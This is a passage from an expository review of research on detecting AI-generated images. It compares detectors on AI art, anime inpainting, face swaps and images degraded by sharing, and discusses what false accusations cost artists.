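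These results describe the tools and generators of 2024. Hive was changing even during the study. By April 2024 it could identify 27 generators, up from nine, and between April and June it became harder to fool by overlaying a picture of a white wall on an AI image. Generators have also changed since then, and later work on art has focused on how such changes affect detectors.

### How a newer generator changes the score

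Li and Stamp (2025), in *Detecting AI-generated Artwork*, got almost the same accuracy as Hive with a much simpler program. They used 6,000 baroque, cubist and expressionist pictures, half of them human-made, and described each with 39 numbers measuring its brightness, color, texture, shapes and noise. A small neural network identified AI-generated pictures from these numbers with 97.6% accuracy, and another type of classifier reached 97.9%. With only ten of the numbers, the network reached 92%.

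The high score is partly a result of how the researchers built the test. All the human-made pictures came from the online collection WikiArt. The AI baroque and expressionist pictures came from one older latent diffusion model, and the AI cubist ones came from a service called DeepAI. The researchers then split the pictures into training and test sets. Any accidental difference between the sources, such as slightly darker WikiArt files, would have appeared in both sets and could have raised the score without helping the classifier detect images from a different generator.

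In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on 35,000 human works and 70,000 images from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Like UnivFD, each detector consists of a frozen vision model and a single trained layer. The team chose each detector's threshold using separate images from the same sources, then kept it fixed.

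For the new test, a program wrote descriptions of 10,000 human works that the detectors hadn't seen, 1,000 in each of ten styles. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium then generated one picture from each description. The table compares results on the older generators with results on the new one. In both tests, the human works came from the same collection.

| Vision model | Balanced accuracy, old → new | Recall, old → new | False-positive rate, new test | AUC, new test |
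|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.7% → 78.3% | 99.7% → 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| ConvNeXt | 97.3% → 76.4% | 97.3% → 55.6% | 2.7% | 0.93 |
| EfficientNet | 95.2% → 71.6% | 94.8% → 47.5% | 4.3% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% → 71.3% | 96.2% → 46.2% | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.6% → 66.9% | 92.9% → 41.9% | 8.2% | 0.80 |

The detectors missed 43% to 58% of the new images but rarely flagged human work as AI-generated. This pattern resembles the sink effect in tests on photographs.

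For CLIP, much of the loss comes from the threshold, since its AUC was still 0.97. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a better threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 90%. A developer could lower the threshold without any images from the new generator by deciding how many human works the detector may wrongly flag, but more artists would then have their work mislabelled as AI-generated.

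The results also differed by style. The table gives balanced accuracy on the new test.

| Style | Average of five detectors | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 66.0% | 69.4% |
| Romanticism | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| Impressionism | 70.0% | 75.2% |
| Post-Impressionism | 70.3% | 75.4% |
| Expressionism | 70.7% | 75.1% |
| Art Nouveau | 73.6% | 70.9% |
| Surrealism | 73.7% | 83.7% |
| Baroque | 73.8% | 83.3% |
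| Renaissance | 75.0% | 79.5% |
| Ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) | 87.4% | 96.6% |

On average, the detectors caught 34% of the AI images in the realist style, compared with 76% in the ukiyo-e style. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the flat colors and bold outlines of ukiyo-e make AI versions easier to recognize. The generator may also be worse at this style. By one of the team's measures, the generator's ukiyo-e pictures differed from the human originals about 2.5 to 4 times as much as its pictures in other styles did.

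The test covers only one new generator, from 2024. The prompts for its images came from a different process than those for the training images, which may explain part of the drop. The low false-positive rates apply only to works in traditional styles from the collection used for training. They may not hold for work by living digital artists, which Optic and Illuminarty wrongly flagged far more often in the 2024 study.

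### Anime and partial edits

Thakur and colleagues tested only pictures that were entirely human-made or entirely generated. AniPrO, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, adds a class in between. It contains 5,000 human-drawn anime pictures, 5,000 in which AI has inpainted a region, and 5,000 generated from text. Detectors classify each picture only as "real" or "AI", and both the inpainted and the fully generated pictures count as AI.

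The team also had vision-language models describe each picture and score its lighting and texture, fine detail, spatial structure, line quality and signs of deliberate control by an artist. The most useful single measure was the gap between the lighting and detail scores, since AI pictures often looked convincing overall but had incoherent details. This gap alone gave a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

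In the main test, a model judged each picture either alone or with the descriptions. Gemini wrote the descriptions in both cases below. The table also shows results for two image classifiers the team trained and for five anime enthusiasts, who judged a tenth of the pictures.

| Judge | False-positive rate | Recall, inpainted | Recall, generated from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, picture only | 1.4% | 18.1% | 96.8% |
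| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with descriptions | 6.2% | 50.1% | 97.0% |
| GLM-4.5V, picture only | 18.3% | 29.6% | 69.7% |
| GLM-4.5V, with descriptions | 41.6% | 65.7% | 96.7% |
| Convolutional network | 47.8% | 65.6% | 98.2% |
| Vision transformer | 16.5% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| Anime enthusiasts | 38.1% | 47.9% | 83.3% |

Gemini recognized nearly all the pictures generated from text but missed most of the inpainted ones until it had the descriptions. With them, its balanced accuracy on inpainted and human-drawn pictures rose from 58% to 72%. The descriptions also raised the share of inpainted pictures that GLM-4.5V caught by 36 percentage points, but they raised the share of human drawings it wrongly flagged by 23 points. Liu and colleagues think models mistake simplified shading and distorted perspective for errors by a generator.

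The enthusiasts' balanced accuracy in telling inpainted pictures from human-drawn ones was 55%, close to guessing, so familiarity with anime helped them little in spotting partial edits. The AI pictures all came from Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX.1, and newer generators may be harder to detect.

### What an accusation costs an artist

Wrongly flagging a painting as AI-generated can amount to accusing the artist of lying. With the 2.7% false-positive rate of Thakur and colleagues' ConvNeXt detector, an artist who uploads 50 works would have about a 75% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. The errors would probably cluster, because an artist's works resemble one another. Some artists would then get many false flags and most would get none.

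In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) describe how accusations of AI use are handled in a Chinese community where people commission anime-style illustrations. They interviewed 17 people who had taken part in an "AI duidu", or drawing bet. The accused artist draws a new picture on a livestream, often on a subject the accuser has chosen. Experienced artists and buyers then vote on whether the artist used AI in the disputed work. Each side commonly stakes two to three times the price of the commission.

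Some accusations began with software. One artist learned of the suspicion from a risk warning on their shop page, and in another case a commission platform identified the pictures as AI-generated. Some accusers pointed to extra fingers, contradictory lighting or a necklace that broke off. The same kinds of inconsistency led Ha and colleagues' experts to wrongly accuse human artists.

If an accused artist refused to draw, others could treat it as a sign of guilt, and some artists who posted videos to prove their innocence only attracted more suspicion. Streams typically lasted about two hours, and some had hundreds of viewers. One artist whose bet was canceled later reported cyberbullying to the police. Another learned only after losing that finishing the drawing by hand wasn't enough to win.

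None of the completed bets in the study ended in the artist's favor, but this doesn't mean the accusations were correct. Only three of the 17 people interviewed had been accused, and the researchers didn't try to determine who had used AI. Watching an artist draw on a livestream can't establish how they made an earlier picture, because a skilled artist may still have used AI for it, and one who didn't may draw badly while strangers watch.

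YouTube creators, like illustrators who sell commissions, can be suspected of using AI art. Jordan writes in *Not Everything is AI Art* that for the last couple of years, every video on their YouTube channel has attracted comments condemning its supposed AI artwork.

Ha and colleagues advise artists to keep unfinished versions or time-lapse recordings of their work. These are stronger evidence than a later demonstration because they show the disputed picture itself being made.

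### Work made partly with AI

Even a complete record of how an artist made a picture may not settle a dispute over whether they used AI. The community that Shen and colleagues studied discouraged AI but had no agreed definition of using it. Members disagreed about using AI for ideas, pose references, tracing and automated brushes. Copyright raises a similar question because, according to Ha and colleagues, the US Copyright Office's position in 2024 was to protect only the human contributions to a mixed work.

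Ha and colleagues also tested two kinds of mixed work. They collected 40 pictures that people said they had generated with AI and then painted over, and both human judges and detectors frequently called these AI-generated. They also enlarged 70 human works with an AI tool, and these were judged about the same as unaltered human works. They report both results only as charts of confidence ratings, without expert judgments, so they don't give an error rate for either kind.

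In AniPrO's inpainted pictures, a person drew most of the image and AI filled in the rest, the reverse of the painted-over ones. The benchmark labels the inpainted pictures as AI, but Gemini classified 82% of them as real when given only the image.

In both studies, the verdicts tended to match whatever had produced most of the pixels, which can be a poor guide to authorship. A face may be the most important part of a portrait even if it covers little of the canvas. If an artist traces an AI-generated picture by hand, the composition came from a model, but there are no generated pixels for a detector to find.

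## One detector for several kinds of fake

Someone checking a suspicious picture usually doesn't know whether to look for a swapped face, a repainted region or signs that the whole image was generated, so a detector for everyday use has to handle all of them. Most detectors, however, come from research on a single kind of fake. *ForensicHub* (2025) identifies four separate fields, which study manipulated faces, local edits, fully generated images and altered documents, each with its own datasets, models and test procedures.

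### Why the cues conflict

A face swap leaves evidence mainly along the blending seam, while the evidence in a fully generated image is spread thinly over the whole picture. A detector might, for example, give each of 100 patches a fake score and then have to combine the scores into one.

| Image | Average patch score | Highest patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic, with one unusual patch | 0.10 | 0.5 |
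| Face swap covering five patches | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Wholly generated, with a weak trace everywhere | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The average score separates the generated image from the authentic one but barely changes for the swap, while the highest score detects the swap but ranks the generated image below the authentic one. A network could learn to use both, but training with a single "fake" label doesn't ensure that it will. If 90 of every 100 training fakes are wholly generated and 10 are swaps, a network that misses every swap but gets everything else right still classifies 95% of a balanced training set correctly.

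Ant Group's GuangJian Team had a similar problem with its detector DeFakerOne, described in *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026). The first version was trained on two million images from all four fields, most of them documents. It was 54.5% accurate in a test on local edits, while a version trained only on local edits reached 74.6%. A later version, trained on 12.5 million images split more evenly among the fields, reached 91.1%, though it also had six times as much data.

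Different kinds of fake can also push the network's weights in different directions during training. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss falls fastest in the direction (2, 1) for swaps and (−1, 1) for generated images. Training on an equal mixture follows the average, (0.5, 1). The loss on swaps then falls by 2 units per step, compared with 5 when training on swaps alone, and the loss on generated images falls by 0.5, compared with 2 when training on those alone. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports such conflicts even between two kinds of whole-image processing, an autoencoder round trip and restoration by a GAN. It addresses them by training a separate network on each and combining the networks afterwards.

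### What transfers from one kind to another

Du, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?*, measured how well a detector trained on one kind of fake detects the others. They trained CLIP's image encoder on each kind separately, adjusting all its weights, and tested it on fakes made by methods absent from the training data. The table gives the AUCs, with the last row for an encoder trained on all three kinds and on altered documents.

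| Trained on | Tested on manipulated faces | Tested on wholly generated images | Tested on local edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated faces | 81.8% | 76.4% | 46.1% |
| Wholly generated images | 57.0% | 92.9% | 41.6% |
| Local edits | 58.6% | 47.1% | 85.4% |
| All kinds | 79.0% | 89.9% | 82.2% |

Only one of the six transfers between kinds was much better than guessing. Training on manipulated faces helped with wholly generated images, probably because that group includes some fully generated faces. Neither of the first two detectors worked on local edits, which they tended to score lower than authentic images.

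Pooling all the kinds of fake lowered the score on each by about three points. Du and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the network's features. That seems too strong, since the pooled detector averaged 84% over the three tests and the best single-kind detector averaged 68%.

Freezing CLIP and training only a small set of added weights also removed most of the drop in performance from pooled training. The resulting detector, SICA, scored 92.3%, 95.7% and 88.0% after pooled training, within about half a point of versions trained on each kind of fake alone. The team suggests that CLIP already separates portraits, documents and everyday scenes, so the detector can keep a different cue for each. SICA still needs examples of every kind of fake, since it had an AUC of only 46.7% on local edits when trained on everything else.

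The DeFakerOne paper reports the same lack of transfer on the same collection of images. A version trained only on wholly generated images was 28.3% accurate on manipulated faces, and one trained only on manipulated faces was 45.8% accurate on wholly generated images. The 28.3% figure suggests that most of the test images were fakes and that the detector missed most of them.

The version trained on local edits did better, with 64.3% on faces and 74.5% on wholly generated images. This seems to contradict the table above, but that version's training data included So-Fake-Set, which also contains wholly generated images, so it may not have been trained on local edits alone.

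*Venus-DeFakerOne* argues that transfer between kinds of fake depends more on the method used to make them than on the field they belong to. Adding wholly generated images and documents to the local-edit training data lowered the average result on local edits by 1.6%, but raised results by 9% to 20% on three test sets that involve generative edits. This fits the finding that many inpainting programs, like image generators, leave a decoder's trace across the whole picture. More data of one kind doesn't necessarily help. Adding 14 million face images lowered the detector's performance on faces by 4.9%.

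### Results by family in AIGIBench

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, introduced AIGIBench, which reports accuracy on authentic and fake images separately. They retrained 11 detectors on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on 25 sets of fakes. One category of these fakes is personalized generation, in which a model makes new pictures of a particular person from a reference photograph.

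The averages in the table are calculated from the published scores and leave out ProGAN because the detectors were trained on it. SAFE had the highest overall accuracy of the 11 detectors.

| Family | Average recall, 11 detectors | SAFE: recall / false-positive rate | UnivFD, retrained: recall / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer GANs | 56% | 79% / 3% | 93% / 31% |
| Text-to-image models | 61% | 82% / 4% | 83% / 28% |
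| Personalized generation | 66% | 98% / 3% | 88% / 24% |
| Face swaps | 6% | 18% / 4% | 19% / 27% |
| Social media and AI-art sites | 17% | 12% / 0.2% | 53% / 32% |

Three detectors, including NPR, detected no face swaps at all. UnivFD flagged 19% of face swaps as fake, but it flagged a larger share of authentic images, so its recall isn't evidence that it found any trace of the swap. One exception is SAFE, which detected 57% of swaps made with Inswapper but only 1% of those made with SimSwap.

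None of the detectors was trained on face swaps. The results therefore show that training a detector on generated images doesn't enable it to recognize swaps, but a single detector might still be able to recognize both if trained on both. Li and colleagues recommend adding swaps to the training data.

Even within a family, one generator's images can be much harder to detect than the rest. SAFE detected at least 88% of the images from six of the seven text-to-image models but only 2% of those from DALL-E 3.

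### Two branches in one model

A detector can handle conflicting cues by giving each its own part of the network. *On the Holistic Approach for Detecting Human Image Forgery* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HuForDet, which examines pictures of people using one branch for the face and another for the whole picture.

A program first finds and crops up to five faces. The face branch passes each crop through four sets of filters. Two search the ordinary pixel data for distorted features and textures. The other two subtract a blurred copy from the original. A slight blur brings out fine detail, such as a blending edge, while a strong one brings out broader irregularities. The network adjusts the mix of blur levels at each point and the weight given to each set of filters.

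Meanwhile, a vision-language model examines the whole picture and writes down anything implausible, such as an extra finger. The program turns this text into numerical features and estimates how confident the model is, from 0 to 1. A final network combines the two branches and is supposed to rely less on the written analysis when confidence is low. Average confidence was 0.80 for images generated from text prompts and 0.18 for face swaps. (The published formula applies the confidence to the face features instead, which is probably a mistake.)

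Besides FaceForensics++, the test set includes UniAttack+, which mixes manipulated and fully generated faces, and Diff-Cele, which contains generated full-body pictures of celebrities. The table lists AUCs.

| Detector | Designed for | Retrained for this test? | FaceForensics++ | UniAttack+ | Diff-Cele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blending detector | Face swaps | No | 82.2% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
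| M2F2-Det | Manipulated faces | Yes | 87.2% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| UnivFD | Synthetic images | No | 70.2% | 83.2% | 94.9% |
| NPR | Synthetic images | Yes | 82.1% | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| HuForDet | Both | Yes | 87.8% | 90.7% | 95.1% |

The self-blending detector and UnivFD have opposite strengths, but the team used both as released. The retrained detectors differ much less. M2F2-Det, designed for faces, reached 90.4% on full-body pictures, and NPR reached 82.1% on manipulated faces. Much of a detector's specialization therefore seems to come from its training data rather than its design.

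HuForDet has its clearest lead on the mixed set, but little of that lead comes from its second branch. On separate validation images, the face branch alone had an overall AUC of 90.4%, and adding the second branch raised it to 91.5%. The gain was larger on full-body pictures, from 88.1% to 91.1%. When the team joined the two branches' features without the confidence score, the AUC fell to 75.8%, so even branches trained separately can interfere with each other when combined.

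The second branch also needs a lot of computing power because it includes a language model with seven billion parameters. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of authentic images, HuForDet detected only 33% of the fakes, and NPR detected 24%. The test images came from the same three sources as the training images, so these results provide little evidence of performance on images from new generators.

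### Training on authentic faces

A developer could avoid choosing between cues by training the detector on what authentic images look like and treating everything else as fake. *Only Train Once* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to faces with a detector called FADNet.

The detector's training set contained 10,000 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) and 10,000 distorted copies of FFHQ photographs. Each copy had three to five random distortions, including blended patches, color shifts, checkerboard patterns and JPEG compression. The name "one-class" is slightly inaccurate because the distorted copies are a second class, although no face generator made them.

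For each picture, FADNet outputs two numbers that are never negative, the evidence $e_1$ that the face is authentic and the evidence $e_0$ that it isn't. Its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{2}{e_0 + e_1 + 2}.$$

With no evidence, the uncertainty $u$ is 1. With 8 units of evidence that the face is authentic and none that it is fake, $u$ is 2/10, or 0.2. Training rewards low uncertainty for authentic faces and penalizes evidence of either type for the distorted copies. It also pulls the features of authentic faces close together. FADNet then classifies a picture as fake if $u$ is above 0.691.

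The detector averaged 95.3% accuracy on DF40, a collection covering about 40 methods of faking a face. On face swaps, it scored 97.4% for Inswapper and 91.2% for SimSwap. On wholly generated faces, it scored 93.5% for StyleGAN2 and 97.1% for the newer FLUX.2.

FADNet was much weaker on e4e, which rebuilds a real face with StyleGAN (70.8% accuracy), and on the text-to-image model DeepFloyd IF (50.8%). Its accuracy and F1 score on DeepFloyd IF imply that it caught only about 3% of those images. Its average precision there was 82.7%, so it ranked many of the fakes above real images, but its threshold for labeling an image fake was too high to catch them.

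The high scores may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The authentic test faces also came from FFHQ, a collection of sharp, similarly framed portraits, while many of the swaps in DF40 come from compressed video frames, so FADNet might partly be separating FFHQ portraits from other images.

Two of the paper's experiments fit that explanation. Removing compression from the distortions lowered average accuracy to 78.7%, more than removing any other group of distortions. Replacing the network with DINOv2, which is usually better at recognizing content than fine texture, lowered average accuracy to 82.8%. But Jiang and colleagues report few false alarms after several common kinds of image processing. A test on authentic faces from phones and social media would help settle the question.

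FADNet still needed actual fakes to set its threshold, which the team chose using validation images from DF40. It also can't distinguish swapped faces from generated ones, because it measures only how unfamiliar a picture is.

### Three answers instead of two

*From Detection to Localization* (Gallina, Fiorucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that classifies images as real, fully generated or tampered, and maps the altered pixels in tampered images. With separate labels, the network no longer has to put a photograph with one repainted object in the same class as an image generated from text.

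The detector passes a picture through a frozen DINOv2 encoder and takes features from several layers. A small trained network weights these features and converts them into three probabilities that add up to 1. If "tampered" is the most likely class, a second network uses features from individual patches to draw the map. In training, one part of the loss penalizes wrong labels, and another pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

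A detector with three classes can label an image "real" even when its probabilities favor the image being fake. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for real, 0.3 for fully generated and 0.3 for tampered. The output is "real" because that class has the highest single probability, although the two fake classes total 0.6. Someone who only wants to know whether a picture is fake should add those two probabilities before applying a threshold.

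The choice of encoder mattered most for tampered images. The table shows the share of each class that the detector labeled correctly on SID-Set, which contains all three classes.

| Encoder | Real | Fully generated | Tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.1% | 95.9% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 99.8% | 93.3% |

Gallina and colleagues think CLIP misses small edits because it was trained to summarize the whole picture. However, the CLIP version also used smaller images, 224 pixels wide instead of 518, which could explain part of the gap.

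The paper doesn't list which wrong label each image received, but its scores imply that the detector mainly confuses authentic photographs with tampered ones and rarely confuses either with fully generated images. In a second test on SID-Set, using a version trained on So-Fake-Set, recall and F1 for fully generated images were both 99.7%, so about 99.7% of the "fully generated" verdicts were correct. If the classes were of similar size, hardly any authentic images received that verdict, so most of the 4% of authentic images that the detector got wrong must have been called "tampered". About 3% of its "real" verdicts were also wrong, and most of those images must have been tampered, because the detector missed so few generated ones.

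On So-Fake-Set, the detector chose the right class for 92.4% of images, close to the 93.2% of So-Fake-R1, a much larger vision-language model. Its maps were far better, with a mean IoU of 0.78 compared with 0.49. But the team measured the maps on every tampered image, including those the detector had labeled real or fully generated. In actual use, those images would get no map.

The detector also processes only the central 518 by 518 pixels, so it can miss an edit near the edge of a large photograph. For very small edits, it tends to mark too large an area.

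Training a network to mark the edited regions of an image can also make it better at judging whether the image is fake. In *Venus-DeFakerOne*, adding masks to the training raised the average AUC on six datasets of local edits by 3.3 points, though more than half of the total gain came from one dataset.

The three labels don't fit every fake. When an instruction-based edit redraws the whole photograph, a developer could reasonably label the result either tampered or fully generated, and that choice would determine which cue the network learns for that class.

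### Kinds of fake compared

The table combines these results with measurements from earlier sections. Most detectors have only two labels, so the only error they can make on a fake is to label it authentic. The last column names a detector that makes this error. The percentages come from different tests, so they aren't comparable between rows.

| Kind of fake | Cue | Detector that catches it | What it is mistaken for |
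|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Seam, and mismatch between the face and its surroundings | Face-swap detector (GenD, AUC 99.6% on still images) | Authentic, by synthetic-image detectors (average recall 6%) |
| Wholly generated image | Generator's trace across the picture | Synthetic-image detector (PE-SMP, average accuracy 97.2%) | Authentic, by face-swap detectors (GenD, AUC 23.9% on generated faces) |
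| Inpainting, whole picture decoded | Autoencoder's trace outside the edit | Detector trained on reconstructions (DDA, recall 97.9%) | Untouched, by methods that look for local contrast (CAT-Net, pixel F1 0.02) |
| Inpainting, original background restored | Contrast between the edit and its surroundings | Localization method (CAT-Net, pixel F1 0.89) | Authentic, by detectors trained on reconstructions (DDA, recall 19.5%) |
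| Background from another photograph | Mismatch between the two photographs | Splice detector (TruFor, AUC 91.4%) | An edit to the subject, by localization methods that mark the wrong part |
| Instruction-based edit | Editor's trace across the picture | Localization method fine-tuned on the same editor (AUC at least 98.7%) | Authentic, by detectors used as released (B-Free, recall 3% on Nano Banana 2) |
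| AI-generated art | Medium-sized patterns in CLIP's features | CLIP classifier trained on art (balanced accuracy 99.7% on familiar generators) | Human art, by the same classifier when the generator is new (recall 56.8%) |

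## Fakes that have circulated online

Most of the fakes in the tests so far came straight from a generator or an editing program, or had been processed in a way that researchers chose. A fake found online has usually passed through several apps, each of which may shrink it, compress it or surround it with text. Some of the cues in the table above survive these steps much better than others.

### What sharing does to an image

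Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, uploaded 60,000 images to each of three platforms and downloaded them again to measure how the images changed. Facebook shrank any picture wider than 720 pixels to that width and saved it as a JPEG with a quality setting between 61 and 92 out of 100. X limited the width to 1,200 pixels and used a quality setting of 87, while Telegram limited the height to 800 pixels and used 85.

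Facebook shrinks a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 720 by 540, so each new pixel replaces about 31 old ones. Much of the fine texture is gone before compression begins. JPEG compression then acts as a low-pass filter, as *FAIR* (2026) describes it, keeping gradual changes in brightness and discarding rapid ones. At low quality, its block grid also becomes visible.

Photographing a fake on a screen does more damage, because the camera adds its own sensor noise and the screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's. If the screen's pixels fall 1.05 sensor pixels apart, the two grids move out of alignment and back every 21 sensor pixels, producing broad bands called moiré. *Through the Lens* (2025), a study of deepfake videos filmed from screens, reports that moiré clearly changed the frequency patterns of images from six generative methods.

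| Step | Effect on the image | Cues it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Averages neighboring pixels | Upsampling patterns, noise, the seam of a face swap |
| JPEG compression | Removes fine detail and adds a block grid | The same cues, and contrast between an edit and its surroundings |
| Screenshot | Redraws the picture at the screen's size, often with a border | Pixel-level patterns, and small edits if the detector shrinks the whole screenshot |
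| Caption, sticker or meme | Covers part of the picture and adds sharp edges | Anything underneath, and the detector may react to the addition |
| Photograph of a screen | Adds camera noise and moiré, and changes colors and angles | Most pixel-level traces |

Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on unshared images and tested them on images before and after sharing. The table gives recall for four of the detectors on fakes from two generators used in training.

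| Detector | Stable Diffusion XL, original → Facebook | StyleGAN2, original → Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 100% → 21% | 100% → 0% |
| P2G | 100% → 97% | 93% → 2% |
| CLIP-D | 100% → 98% | 94% → 80% |
| R50-ND | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |

NPR relies on relations between neighboring pixels, which resizing and compression change. X leaves images of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched, and NPR's recall on the small images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed at 43% there. Recall on the same images fell to 8% on Facebook, so Facebook's processing must have caused the drop.

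CLIP-D and R50-ND were both trained on compressed images, which Dell'Anna and colleagues consider an important reason for their robustness. But MISLNet, another of the six detectors, was also trained on compressed images, and its false-positive rate on portraits still rose from 1% to 59% after Facebook processed those portraits.

Newer detectors are less affected by compression alone. In *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 30 reduced the balanced accuracy of the paper's own detector, CuRe, only from 92.8% to 90.4%, while DDA's fell from 85.0% to 70.5%.

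Results were similar for longer chains of processing in a 2026 competition. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with images from 42 generators, in which half of the images went through one to five random distortions in a row. The winning team's AUC was 99.7% on clean images and 97.2% on distorted ones. The ninth-place team's was 99.5% on clean images but 83.4% on distorted ones.

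### Following four fakes around the web

Simulated distortions leave out much of what people do to pictures. In *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, Karageogiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024) tracked copies of four debunked fakes, one of the Pope and three connected with the Israel-Hamas war, for three to ten months. They found 955 different files, including screenshots, collages and memes.

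Most of the 12 detectors did worse on the last quarter of the copies than on the first, even among copies without visible additions. The average loss was small, about 3% of the AUC. The best detector fell from 84.4% to 80.2%.

The detector NPR had an AUC of 57.9% on all the copies but 41.9% on those without visible additions such as text or a meme's layout. Karageogiou and colleagues think detectors like NPR respond to the added material. If so, these detectors would also flag a genuine photograph that someone had turned into a meme.

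The team also tried replacing a new copy's score with the average score of earlier copies of the same picture. This raised the average AUC by 7.8% in relative terms, or about 5% without NPR, which gained far more than the other detectors. The method can only help with a fake that somebody has submitted before, and four pictures are too few to show how well it would work in general.

### Sent six times, or photographed from a screen

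*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, introduced a larger benchmark, RRDataset, that tests sharing and re-photographing separately. Li, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images, many showing wars, disasters or political events. They sent each image two to six times through up to six of eight platforms, including WhatsApp, WeChat and Instagram. They also "re-digitized" every image by scanning a printout, or by photographing a printout, a screen or a projection.

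An image keeps its original label throughout, so a photograph of a fake on a screen still counts as fake. The table shows recall for six of the 27 systems tested, and overall accuracy across all three versions.

| System | Original | After sharing | After re-digitizing | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 84.1% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 79.4% |
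| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 64.6% |
| UnivFD | 64.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 59.5% |

SAFE was the best at detecting the original fakes but nearly useless once they had been sent through a messaging app. DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can copy an image, withstood sharing but classified almost every image as authentic after re-digitizing. Its balanced accuracy on re-digitized images was 50%, which is not apparent from its overall accuracy of 79.4%. Re-digitizing adds camera noise and moiré, which may be as hard for a diffusion model to copy as the detail of an ordinary photograph.

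Li and colleagues suggest that AIDE held up because it uses features from CLIP that describe a picture's content. That can't fully explain the result, since UnivFD is also built on CLIP and lost nearly half its recall.

The team fine-tuned nearly all of these detectors on part of RRDataset, which gave them an advantage. GPT-4o had no such training and still came close to the best detector. When a later study, *WildAIGC-Bench*, ran released versions of DRCT and AIDE on RRDataset, DRCT scored 60.4% and AIDE scored 57.4%.

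People also struggled to recognize the fakes in an accompanying study with 192 participants. Those who judged scenes of war, disaster and similar subjects recognized 46% of the original fakes, 23% of the shared ones and 29% of the re-digitized ones. After looking at a few more examples, they recognized 42% of the shared fakes and 38% of the re-digitized ones. Every participant saw the examples, so practice may explain part of the gain. In this group, 89% said they leaned towards "AI-generated" when unsure, although the group had called most of the fakes real.

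### Collecting fakes from the news

RRDataset's fakes came mostly from generators that the researchers ran themselves. *WildAIGC-Bench*, published in October 2026 by a team at Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, instead collects fakes that had already circulated. AI models automatically search news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for candidates. A model screens these and drafts a label for each, and people then check the evidence. They accept a creator's admission, a visible generator mark, a published investigation or a comparison with the original photograph. A false caption alone isn't enough, and detectors aren't used to select images.

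The collection contains 600 AI-generated or edited images from 487 web pages, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Some of the fakes, such as openly disclosed advertising, were not meant to deceive. Where a fake appeared inside a post or collage, the team kept both the full file and a crop of the fake.

The benchmark tests 24 configurations (models with fixed settings) in three groups. Ten are visual detectors like those described in earlier sections. Six are specialist multimodal models, which are vision-language models adapted to judge authenticity. The other eight are general-purpose multimodal models such as Gemini and GPT. The table gives group averages and selected results on the cropped images.

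| Configuration | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual detectors, average** | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| DDA | 37.7% | 8.5% | 64.6% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| **Specialist multimodal models, average** | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| UniGenDet | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 58.5% |
| **General-purpose multimodal models, average** | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
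| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |

The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, missed 40% of the fakes. FakeVLM caught more, but only by labeling half the genuine photographs fake. The general-purpose models had one advantage: their instructions gave the benchmark's definition of a fake, which includes AI editing and enhancement, while the visual detectors had to apply whatever definition they had learned in training.

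### Why PE-518 fell from 95% to 61%

The benchmark's team built the detector PE-518 from the Perception Encoder. PE-SMP, which has some of the highest scores on wholly generated images, is built on the same encoder but isn't among the 24 detectors. PE-518's balanced accuracy averaged 95.00% on eight other benchmarks but was 60.55% on this one.

Missed fakes account for the whole drop. PE-518's recall fell from an average of 92.7% to 22.8%, while its false-positive rate fell slightly. A different threshold would barely help, because PE-518's AUC fell from 98.6% to 56.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

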